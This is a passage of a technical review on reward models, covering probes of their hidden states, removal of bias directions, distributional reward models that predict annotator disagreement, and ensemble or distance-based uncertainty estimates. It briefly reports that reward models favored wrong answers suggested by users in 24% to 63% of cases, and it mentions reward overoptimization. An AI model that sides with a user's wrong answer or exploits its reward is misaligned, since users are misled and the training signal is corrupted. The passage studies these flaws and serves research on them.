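Probing studies of reward models have mostly looked for qualities of a response. Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark that covers six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades how harmful responses are. The other labels come from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Each quality has about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples.

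Each probe is a single linear layer. The easy version of each task has two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version adds a third label between them, such as "minorly harmful".

The main results include five language models as baselines, so readers can check whether preference training makes a quality easier to read with a probe. It usually seems to do so for harmlessness.

| Model | Harmlessness, easy | Harmlessness, hard |
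|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5% | 81.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (baseline) | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 79.3% |

The identity of the baselines is not entirely clear. Huo and colleagues list them under the names of ordinary language models but also write that they "have been trained as reward models using preference data". If so, the table compares reward models that had more preference training with reward models that had less.

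For both Mistral models, probes were less accurate at sorting responses into two classes (harmless and not harmless) than into three (harmless, slightly harmful and harmful). Accuracy should be at least as high with two classes, because any three-class answer can be converted by merging the two harmful classes. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, and some probes had probably not finished learning. Low accuracy may therefore reflect the probe's training rather than a lack of information in the hidden state.

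The results for the other five qualities, which seem easy to predict, are even harder to interpret because the probes may always have chosen the most common label. That would explain why two unrelated reward models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have the same six accuracies to within a tenth of a point, although five of UltraRM's appear in a different order, probably by mistake. If the probes did this, always guessing the most common label would be right 54.5% of the time for harmlessness, 90.9% for complexity and 82.2% for verbosity, and would average 74.4% over all six qualities. Four of the five baselines have a lower average. Apart from UltraRM's reordered numbers, no model in the main results beats constant guessing by more than about 0.2 points on any quality except harmlessness.

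The hidden states may still contain information about verbosity. When one label is very common, a probe that can partly tell the labels apart can be less accurate than always guessing the common one. Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy would avoid this problem.

No reward model leads on all six qualities. On the hard version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is best at harmlessness and correctness, Eurus-RM-7B at helpfulness and tulu-2-dpo-13b at complexity and verbosity. Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may underrepresent some qualities, or that training may not balance them well. A reward model can therefore have a high benchmark average and still be weak on the quality people disagree about.

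Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a language model. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated with the resulting language model's win rate at above 0.8. More preference data could well improve both, so this doesn't show that a reward model trains a better language model because probes can read these qualities from it more accurately. They also used distances between hidden states to discard doubtful training samples.

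### Overlapping rewards

ArmoRM is a reward model with 19 reward heads, each of which computes a score for a named quality such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to set how much weight each score gets in the total. Conflicts between heads, such as a high score for helpfulness and a low one for safety, might indicate that a response is contested.

But the heads' scores are highly correlated. Across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the rank correlation is 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, and 0.86 between safety and honesty. The heads' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the correlation comes mostly from the hidden states, which can contain the same information in several directions.

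A linear probe on ArmoRM's hidden states predicts whether a response scores above or below the median on a head with 74% to 92% accuracy, depending on the head. This is close to circular, because each head's score is a linear function of the hidden state. The accuracy is below 100% mainly because the probe received a compressed version of the hidden state, with 50 entries instead of 4,096.

On HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differ mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head picks the more verbose response 95% of the time. On pairs whose ratings differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picks the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety head picks it 71% of the time. A disagreement between these two heads would therefore be weak evidence that helpfulness and safety conflict.

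Nadaf included a more direct measure of conflict in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. The measure represents each quality, such as helpfulness, as a direction in the hidden state and computes the cosine between directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if orthogonal and −1 if opposite. A cosine below −0.3 counts as a conflict. Nadaf tested helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in ArmoRM and in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs a single score. All cosines were positive, from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so neither model had a conflict by this measure.

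Cosine similarity may be biased against finding conflicts between directions. If each direction points from rejected to preferred responses, all of them will share whatever makes responses better in general, which raises the cosines between them. Nadaf also found that moving Skywork's activations along either a "confidence" or a "hedging" direction raised the score, even though the two concepts are nearly opposites, which makes this bias more plausible. A cosine also describes an average over many responses, so helpfulness and brevity could go together in most of them and still conflict in the particular pair on which annotators disagree.

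The library's main result is that how much a component contributed to the score didn't predict how much the score changed when Nadaf swapped the component's activations between the preferred and the rejected response. In Skywork, the last three multilayer perceptrons (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) contributed most on a pair about helpfulness, but swapping them had almost no effect. Swapping the first multilayer perceptron in the network changed the score by about 30 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, with other parts of the network compensating for a late change.

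That explanation doesn't work for the last component, because no later layer could compensate. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Perhaps the swap had no effect because it missed the last token, which could happen if the responses differ in length, or because the component contributed about equally to both. Nadaf also tested only one pair for each of three qualities in each model, so these numbers are weak evidence of the discrepancy's size.

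### Directions that can be removed

Interventions work better for some unwanted influences on the score than for others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for biases and tried to remove them from the hidden state. For each bias they took responses with and without the feature in question, such as long and short correct answers, and subtracted the average hidden state of one set from that of the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along p. With a linear reward head, this gives

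new score = w · h − (w · p)(p · h).

The score therefore changes only if w and p are not orthogonal.

It worked for length, the position of an answer in a list, and expressions of uncertainty. In the oldest of the five models, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than one percentage point in each of the three cases.

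"Uncertainty" here means hedging in the text of a response. All five models scored "The answer is..." higher than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", even when the answer was wrong. After the intervention, they still scored the direct version higher on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly, but scored the hedged version higher on questions whose answers they had ranked incorrectly. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about the reward model's reliability, which the bias against hedging had masked. The questions had known answers, and a model can be unreliable on such questions even if all competent people agree.

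The method also sometimes removed useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. An unbiased model should prefer high confidence only for correct answers. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

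When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A preference for the writing style of particular language models also seemed too complex for a single direction to capture.

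A direction for contestedness might resemble the directions for length or sycophancy. But people disagree about responses for many reasons, from verbosity to safety, so contested pairs may not share a single direction. Averaging over these pairs could then cancel out directions that would each work well for one cause. A separate probe for each cause might detect more of the disagreement.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for such causes without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then try to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a reward model called SARM computes its score as a weighted sum of such features. One feature is active on calculations and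 programming, and another on ethical considerations. Developers can change the model's preferences by changing a feature's weight. A feature that is active on responses that divide annotators could be detectable even if its weight were zero, but the paper's experiments concern interpretability, control and accuracy, not annotator disagreement.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to suppress features that make a reward model reverse its preference when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. These reversals are a fault of the model. They may be more common on pairs that annotators disagree about, where small changes can be enough to change the model's preference, but they can also occur on pairs that all annotators judge alike.

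### From conflicting qualities to divided people

A response can be helpful but verbose without causing disagreement. Suppose response A is one unit more helpful than B and also one unit longer. Each person multiplies each difference by the weight they give that quality, then adds the results. The table shows two populations.

| Population | Weight of helpfulness | Weight of length | A's advantage |
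|---|---|---|---|
| First, everyone | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second, one half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second, other half | 1 | −3 | −2 |

Suppose everyone in one population finds responses A and B equally good, while in a second population half the people clearly prefer A and the other half clearly prefer B. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, both populations split 50–50, but persistent disagreement (τ) is 0 in the first and 0.58 in the second. The conflict between helpfulness and brevity is the same in both.

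Annotators can also disagree when the qualities they judge don't conflict. If A and B are equally helpful and A is longer, everyone in the first population leans towards B, while the second population is still divided.

In general, let d be the list of differences between the two responses, one for each quality, and let a be the list of one person's weights. That person's preference for A has the strength a · d. Across people, its variance is

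dᵀΣd,

where Σ is a table (the covariance matrix) of how much people's weights vary and which of them vary together. With two qualities, this is the squared difference in helpfulness times the variance of its weight, plus the same for length, plus a term for weights that vary together. In the second population only the weight of length varies, with a variance of 4, so the variance of preferences is 1² × 4 = 4.

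Probes for qualities, such as those in MRMBench, can at best supply d. Σ describes how much annotators differ in the weight they give each quality. A reward model trained on pooled votes learns roughly the average weight people give each quality, but its loss doesn't require it to store how much those weights vary.

Some findings hint at a link between conflicting qualities and disagreement. Zhang and colleagues identified verbosity as a frequent cause of disagreement. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conflict between probes for different ethical frameworks correlates with how much a language model's own answers vary, at 0.30 to 0.36. The study did not compare the conflict with human disagreement, and ambiguous scenarios may have caused both the conflict and the variation in answers.

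Researchers could test the link with existing data by reading the qualities of both responses from a frozen reward model, calculating d for each pair, and fitting Σ to the individual votes in MultiPref or HelpSteer2. The resulting probe, which squares differences, should be better than the margin and the difference in length at predicting which pairs in new prompts are contested. A model with a single set of weights for everyone would be another useful comparison, since it can already explain split votes on close calls.

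Success would link qualities to split votes, but showing that the splits reflect lasting differences between people would require the repeated judgments that Saravanan and colleagues propose. If the splits do reflect such differences, the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer should grow with the predicted variance dᵀΣd.

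## Predicting a distribution of rewards from the hidden state

Developers can also train a distributional reward model, which predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of one score. This captures the spread of people's opinions directly, without separate probes for helpfulness or length. The mildly amusing joke should get a narrow distribution, and the divisive joke should get a wide one or one with two peaks.

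How developers train these models determines what the results show about hidden states. If developers freeze an existing reward model and train only a new head, the information the head uses to predict disagreement must already be in the hidden state. If they retrain the whole network on labels that record disagreement, the hidden state changes too, so success shows only that a network can learn to predict disagreement from the text. An ordinary reward model may still lack that information.

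### A mean and a variance for each response

In the simplest design, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model has two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. People's rewards for the response are assumed to follow a normal distribution with these values. If the rewards for A and B are independent,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training minimizes −log of the probability of each observed choice. A larger σ for either response pulls the predicted vote towards 50–50.

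In their artificial problem, where people disagree only about the items from 0.8 up, the model correctly gave those items high variances. For HH-RLHF they calculated

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²),

the share of the variation in rewards that the text explains. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. The predicted spread therefore grew when the researchers mixed two objectives and left out which one applied. This is a good check because they knew what the hidden context was, but r² describes a whole dataset and doesn't identify the responses that divide people.

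Assuming independence can make the formula overestimate disagreement about a pair when the same people like both responses. Annotators may disagree about how good each response is but agree on which is better. Suppose half of the annotators love edgy jokes and give two of them rewards of 4.2 and 4, while the other half hate them and give 0.2 and 0. Everyone prefers the first joke, but the formula predicts that only 53% do, because the mean rewards differ by 0.2 and each joke's rewards have a standard deviation of 2.

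### Why votes reveal little about the variance

The formula depends only on the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread. A difference of 0.74 with a σ of 1 for each response predicts a 70–30 vote, and so does a difference of 7.4 with a σ of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and every σ by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged.

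Scaling every variance by the same factor would be harmless, because it would not change the order of the responses from least to most divisive. However, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ between prompts without changing any predicted vote. Only the network's shared weights keep the variances comparable across prompts, which is a weak basis for flagging the most divisive responses when the prompts differ.

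Votes are least informative about the variance when they are evenly split, because the formula gives 50% for any two responses with the same mean, whatever their variances are. A single pair also can't show which response has the larger variance, since the formula uses only the sum of the two.

### Adding the strength of preferences

Zhang and colleagues get around part of this problem by using the strength of each preference. Their mean-variance model treats the difference between two rewards as normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

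σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the labels from all annotators.

The fixed cutoffs set the scale of the variance. When two responses have equal mean rewards and a combined standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences. Preferences split evenly between the two responses in both cases, but their strength distinguishes the cases.

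The correlation ρ accounts for annotators who judge both responses alike. Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of annotators who call a tie, times a constant they tune. This is a rough substitute for measuring the correlation. In the example of the two edgy jokes, nobody calls a tie, so ρ would be 0 even though the two rewards are perfectly correlated.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Ratings avoid the ambiguity of votes because they directly show how much annotators differ about a single response. To detect divided opinion, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. This product is highest when half of the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5. The mean-variance model instead flags a pair when |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) is low, with λ tuned on 500 separate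 examples.

The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting individual annotators' preferences and its AUROC for detecting contested pairs.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, individual labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
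| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best AUROCs are 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the single-score models. If each test set has about 70 strongly contested pairs, as estimated earlier, the margin of error is about 0.08. Both of the best results would then be clearly better than guessing, but the gap between 0.582 and 0.648 could be due to chance. The version with the original loss barely learned to predict preferences, so its results are a poor measure of how well that design can work.

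The mean-variance model predicts preferences as accurately as the single-score models while also predicting a spread. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 is still weak, and the comparison doesn't include a detector based on length alone.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network beneath the new outputs, for up to ten passes through the data, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network's weights. This training could change the hidden states, so the results leave open whether the single-score models' hidden states contained the same information. Freezing one of those models and training the rating classifier on its hidden states would settle this.

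The researchers also ran the classifier on five language models' answers to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and inspected the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 42% of them, some answers complied and others refused, and 16% were underspecified. In the HelpSteer2 data, only 4% of contested pairs involved complying versus refusing. The classifier may therefore be best at detecting disputes that lead to very high and very low ratings, and worse at detecting common but milder disagreements about length. The WildBench prompts had no repeated human ratings to check the classifier's predictions against.

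### Two anchors for each response

Fang and colleagues propose a way to identify both the mean and the variance. In addition to the votes, each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If rewards are normal, the probability of exceeding threshold k is

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ).

With z_k for the value at which Φ(z_k) = q_k, two anchors give two equations for two unknowns:

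σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above −1 and 16% put it above 1, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, μ is still 0 but σ is 2. The second response is more divisive, and its shares are closer together because fewer people place it between the thresholds.

In simulations with known means and variances, the method recovered both much better than a model trained only on preferences. But in the experiments on real preference data, the anchors came from a model rather than from people. Fang and colleagues scored every response with either one Skywork reward model or one DeepSeek language model acting as a judge, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

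Each response then has one score from one source, so the anchors contain no information about how much people disagreed. If the network could predict that score perfectly, training on the anchor labels would push σ toward zero for every response, even those that divided people. A large σ can mean that the other model's score is hard for the network to predict. The human votes still influence the variance, but Fang and colleagues discarded all pairs with a 50–50 split.

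The anchors improved accuracy in some settings. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 73% to 82% with Skywork anchors. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, accuracy was 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. The Skywork anchor baseline alone reaches 93%, so much of the gain on MultiPref may come from copying a stronger model. The anchors also reduced the correlation between predicted means and variances, which is desirable but doesn't show that the variances match human disagreement.

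The method would be more informative with anchors from several people per response. HelpSteer2 already contains suitable labels, since the shares of ratings that are at least 2 and at least 4 correspond to two thresholds. The resulting variance would still include differences in how strictly people rate, even when they prefer the same response.

### Distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes the ratings of the divisive joke badly. If half of the audience gives it 0 and the other half 4, the best-fitting normal distribution has its peak at 2, a rating that nobody gave.

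The rating classifier can put half the probability on each end of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a version for pairwise comparisons, which predicts probabilities p_i for evenly spaced reward levels. The probability that A wins is the sum of p_i(A) · p_j(B) over all pairs in which A's level i is higher than B's level j, plus half the sum over the ties. If A is equally likely to get 0 or 4 and B always gets 2, A wins half the time. As with normal distributions, a vote alone can't distinguish this case from one in which both responses always get 2.

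Quantile models describe a distribution by the values below which a given share of it lies. QRM, a reward model by Nicolai Dorka, predicts a fixed set of quantiles. The standard loss for a prediction p of quantile q, when the actual rating is y, is

q(y − p) if y ≥ p, and (1 − q)(p − y) otherwise.

With q = 0.9, the loss for underestimating a rating is nine times the loss for overestimating it by the same amount, so the best p lies above about 90% of ratings. For the ratings 0, 0, 4 and 4, the 25% quantile is 0 and the 75% quantile is 4. Wang and colleagues point out that predicted quantiles can cross, with the 40% quantile above the 60% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. A single normal distribution cannot represent several peaks, but a classifier can, and closely spaced quantiles can at least reveal a gap between two groups of ratings. Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing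 that designs like these cannot represent several peaks.

Another option is to combine several normal distributions, as *PRISM* does (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the PRISM dataset). The separate peaks are meant to capture conflicting preferences, and the width of each peak is meant to capture uncertainty. The model is trained on pairwise comparisons, but Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices on a pair determine only the average preference. The division into peaks and widths must therefore come from patterns across many pairs and from the model's built-in assumptions.

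*Z-Reward* (2026) scores generated images with a distribution over rating levels, but treats the spread as the model's uncertainty about neighboring levels rather than a record of how annotators voted.

### When the model cannot tell two responses apart

A predicted spread can also be wide for a response that everyone judges alike. Suppose half of a set of mathematical proofs are correct and get a 4 from everyone, while the other half contain a subtle error and get a 0 from everyone. If the hidden state doesn't reveal the error, the best prediction for every proof is a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 4, the same as for the divisive joke.

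In general, the variance of ratings among responses with the same hidden state h has two parts:

Var(rating | h) = average variance within a response + variance of the average ratings between responses.

Variation in ratings comes both from disagreement and inconsistency among annotators rating the same response and from differences in quality between responses that the hidden state doesn't capture. A model trained to predict ratings learns only the total variation. Collecting several ratings for each response doesn't separate the two sources, because a head that can't tell the responses apart still does best by predicting the average of their rating distributions.

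A better training target for disagreement would be the variance of each response's ratings. This would be 0 for every proof and 4 for the joke, so a regression could separate the proofs from the joke if their hidden states differ. The target would still mix persistent disagreement with label noise, and responses with only one rating would provide no target.

### A diffusion head on a frozen reward model

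The diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing an ordinary reward model's hidden state. They removed the reward head from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which has 7.5 billion parameters, froze everything else, and trained a new head with about 12 million parameters on the last token's hidden state.

The head is a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. In training, the researchers add random noise ε to a known rating r₀:

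r_t = √ā_t · r₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε,

where ā_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises. The head receives r_t, t and the hidden state, and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error. To produce a rating, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different ratings, so repeating the process 32 times gives a sample from the predicted distribution. This distribution can have any number of peaks.

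Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the original reward model. The head outputs 19 attributes at once, including helpfulness and instruction following. It was trained on 569,000 samples, each rated on only some of these attributes. The largest source is UltraFeedback, with about 240,000 samples rated by an AI.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on preference pairs. These have no ratings, so they invented targets centered on zero, with the preferred response always one point above the rejected one. If similar responses are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, these targets have two peaks by construction, so several peaks in this version's predictions would be weak evidence that annotators were divided. They used the version with 19 attributes for the comparison with human ratings.

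They compared its samples with the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4, and measured the difference in three ways. The Wasserstein distance is how many points ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the L1 distance compare the probabilities of each rating and don't depend on how far apart the ratings are. Lower is better for all three. The fixed distribution is the same prediction for every response, based on ratings overall.

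| Quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| | Fixed distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| | Single value per response | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| | Fixed distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| | Single value per response | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

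On helpfulness, the diffusion model is best by all three measures. On correctness, the fixed distribution beats it on two of three, although it ignores the response entirely. (The first two helpfulness values for the single-value prediction are identical to those the paper gives for a fixed normal distribution, so they may be a copying error.)

Even the better results don't show that the model predicts disagreement. A model can beat the fixed distribution by predicting each response's average rating and using the same spread for every response. The comparison would need a baseline that does this, such as the original FsfairX score converted to a rating, with a fixed spread added. If the diffusion model also beat that baseline, its predictions of the spread or shape would probably be useful.

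### Do the peaks reflect division?

The number of peaks provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues counted a predicted distribution as having several peaks if its samples fell into separate regions of the rating scale. For helpfulness, the predicted distribution had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings spanned at most one point, 55.5% of those spanning two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. For correctness, the figures were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

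Predicted distributions with several peaks are more common when annotators disagree, but they would be a poor warning sign. About 43% of responses have helpfulness ratings that span two points or more. If developers flagged every response whose predicted distribution has several peaks, they would catch 55.5% of these high-disagreement responses but also flag 37.6% of the others. About 53% of the flags would be correct, compared with 43% for flags assigned at random. This yes-or-no rule has an AUROC of about 0.59. A finer measure, such as the distance between the peaks, might do better.

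The average rating could explain part of the trend. In the earlier example of random variation around a shared opinion of 3, the ratings span two points in 43% of cases. If the shared opinion is 4 and the scale ends there, the same variation can produce only 3s and 4s, so the ratings never span two points. Wide ranges are therefore more common for middling responses even without lasting disagreement. An ordinary score can identify middling responses if developers calibrate it to the rating scale. Comparing how often several peaks appear among responses with the same average rating would test whether the diffusion head adds anything to that score.

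The way the head draws its samples may also distort the peaks. Wang and colleagues use guidance, a technique that exaggerates the effect of the hidden state. At each step, the head predicts the noise once with the hidden state and once without it, and the sampler uses

noise without h + ω · (noise with h − noise without h).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. The default is 7, which gave the best accuracy on a benchmark of ranking responses, and the researchers report no other setting for the comparison with human ratings. Guidance roughly replaces the predicted distribution p(r | h) with one proportional to

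p(r | h)^ω / p(r)^(ω − 1),

where p(r) is the distribution without the hidden state. In the following invented example, the ratings of one response differ only slightly from ratings in general.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in general | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| This response | 8% | 10% | 22% | 38% | 22% |
| This response, with ω = 7 | 60.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

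A small excess of 0s becomes the main peak, with a second peak at 4, so the response looks polarized. The real sampler only approximates the formula, and in other cases guidance narrows the distribution. Repeating the comparison with ω = 1 would show whether the peaks are in the distribution the head learned.

Finally, the peaks may reflect differences between the 19 attributes rather than between annotators. A response that is correct but too long could get high values on some attributes and low values on others even if all annotators agree. The paper reports separate results for helpfulness and correctness, which suggests that the researchers used the matching attribute each time, but it doesn't explain how they selected the samples. Even for one attribute, two peaks could mean that the hidden state doesn't show whether an answer is right, as with the proofs.

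Because the encoder is frozen, the head can only use information about a response that the reward model's hidden state already contained. The results show that this information is somewhat related to human disagreement. They don't show that the hidden state contains more information about disagreement than the score does, because Wang and colleagues did not train a comparable head on the score alone. Wang and colleagues also used the distributions to abstain from doubtful decisions, choose among responses and train a policy, but success in those tasks does not require the spread to match human disagreement.

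### How much the hidden state adds to the outputs

A study of language models as judges includes the comparison with outputs that the diffusion study lacks. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, prompted frozen language models to rate responses and read off the probability of each possible rating. They then learned to correct these probabilities by changing the hidden state h at one layer:

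h′ = h + αVa.

The columns of V are a few directions, a gives the distance moved along each, and α sets the overall strength. A linear function computes a from h and the original rating outputs. The remaining layers, which also stay frozen, turn h′ into a new distribution of ratings. Training uses individual human ratings, so the corrections can change both the average and the spread of the distribution.

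The researchers compared this method with calibrators, which adjust the rating probabilities without access to the hidden state. On HelpSteer2, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between predicted and human ratings was 0.542 before any correction. The best calibrator reduced it to 0.448, and the hidden-state method reduced it to 0.432. The calibrator therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement using the outputs alone. Across 14 benchmarks, the average distance fell from 0.565 to 0.377 with the best calibrator and to 0.352 with the hidden-state method.

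Lyu and colleagues also calculated ideal corrections from human ratings of the same items they were correcting. Changes along a few directions at one layer removed most of the mismatch, so the later layers can produce human-like distributions when they receive the right input. But because these corrections were calculated from the human ratings, they can't establish that the original hidden state predicted those ratings. The learned corrections are better evidence because they work on new items without human ratings. Retraining the judge came somewhat closer to the human distributions but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

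The small advantage over calibrators suggests that a judge's hidden state contains information about human ratings that its outputs lack. Some of that information is about average quality, since the learned corrections raised the rank correlation with average human scores from 0.449 to 0.579 across the benchmarks with ordered ratings. Researchers would have to give the calibrator and the hidden-state method equally accurate averages, then compare only the spreads they predict, to find out how much of the remaining advantage concerns disagreement.

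## What ensembles and other uncertainty estimates measure

Most methods that attach an uncertainty to a reward model's score estimate epistemic uncertainty, which here means how much the score might change if developers retrained the model with a different random start or a different sample of the data. They are not designed to predict the spread of people's ratings. Epistemic uncertainty can be low even for a joke that some people like and others dislike.

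### Several heads, one average

If the K members of an ensemble give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the ensemble's score r̄ and its uncertainty u (the standard deviation) are

r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1) )

The members differ because each starts from different random weights and sometimes also trains on its own random sample of the comparisons. Running K complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers use variants that need less. The one that needs the least puts several small heads on one shared, frozen hidden state, so the large network runs only once per response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of this kind with ten heads and only 20,480 trainable parameters, or 2,048 per head. Another variant gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices. The members can then have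 different hidden states, but each needs its own pass through the network. Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random part of the hidden state, computes the score, and repeats this K times with different parts missing.

When the ensemble members are linear heads on a frozen hidden state, the spread comes from random initial weights that training leaves unchanged. Each training step moves a head's weights along h_chosen − h_rejected, the difference between the two hidden states in a training pair. If the training pairs never differ in some direction, the head keeps its initial weight there. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the training pairs differ only in the first. Two heads will learn about the same weight for the first entry but may keep initial weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. If a new response has a 4 in the second entry, this entry adds 2 to one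 head's score and subtracts 2 from the other's. The heads disagree because the response is unfamiliar, regardless of how people voted on the training pairs.

The spread can also be an artifact, because adding a constant to all of one head's scores changes u but none of the head's predictions. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a loss term that keeps scores centered on zero, and another that keeps each head near its own initial weights so that the heads remain diverse. Measuring the spread of the margin instead of the score removes the effect of added constants entirely.

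### Distance from the training data

Developers can also calculate how unfamiliar a response is without training several heads. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used

u = b √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h), with M = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ,

where h is the new response's hidden state and the sum runs over all chosen and rejected responses in the training data. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number that makes M invertible, and b sets the scale.

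Suppose λ = 1 and the training data contain 100 responses with the hidden state (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). M then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b√(1/101) ≈ 0.10b, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b√(1/2) ≈ 0.71b.

The formula contains no preference labels. If annotators had split evenly over all hundred familiar responses, the next one like them would still get 0.10b. Labels affect the result only indirectly, by shaping the hidden states during reward training. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the distance between the estimated score and a single true reward, so it doesn't account for people whose rewards differ.

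To test the estimate, Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators to label the training data for a 7-billion-parameter one. They then compared the two models' scores for responses that a policy generated during reinforcement learning. The estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between the scores, both for dialogue and for summaries. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries. This is good evidence that the formula detects unreliable scores, but it provides no evidence about human disagreement, because the simulated annotators all shared one reward function.

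The Bayesian version treats the reward head's weights as uncertain. It starts with the assumption that they are probably near zero and updates this assumption on the comparisons. The exact result is hard to compute, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance matrix is H⁻¹, where

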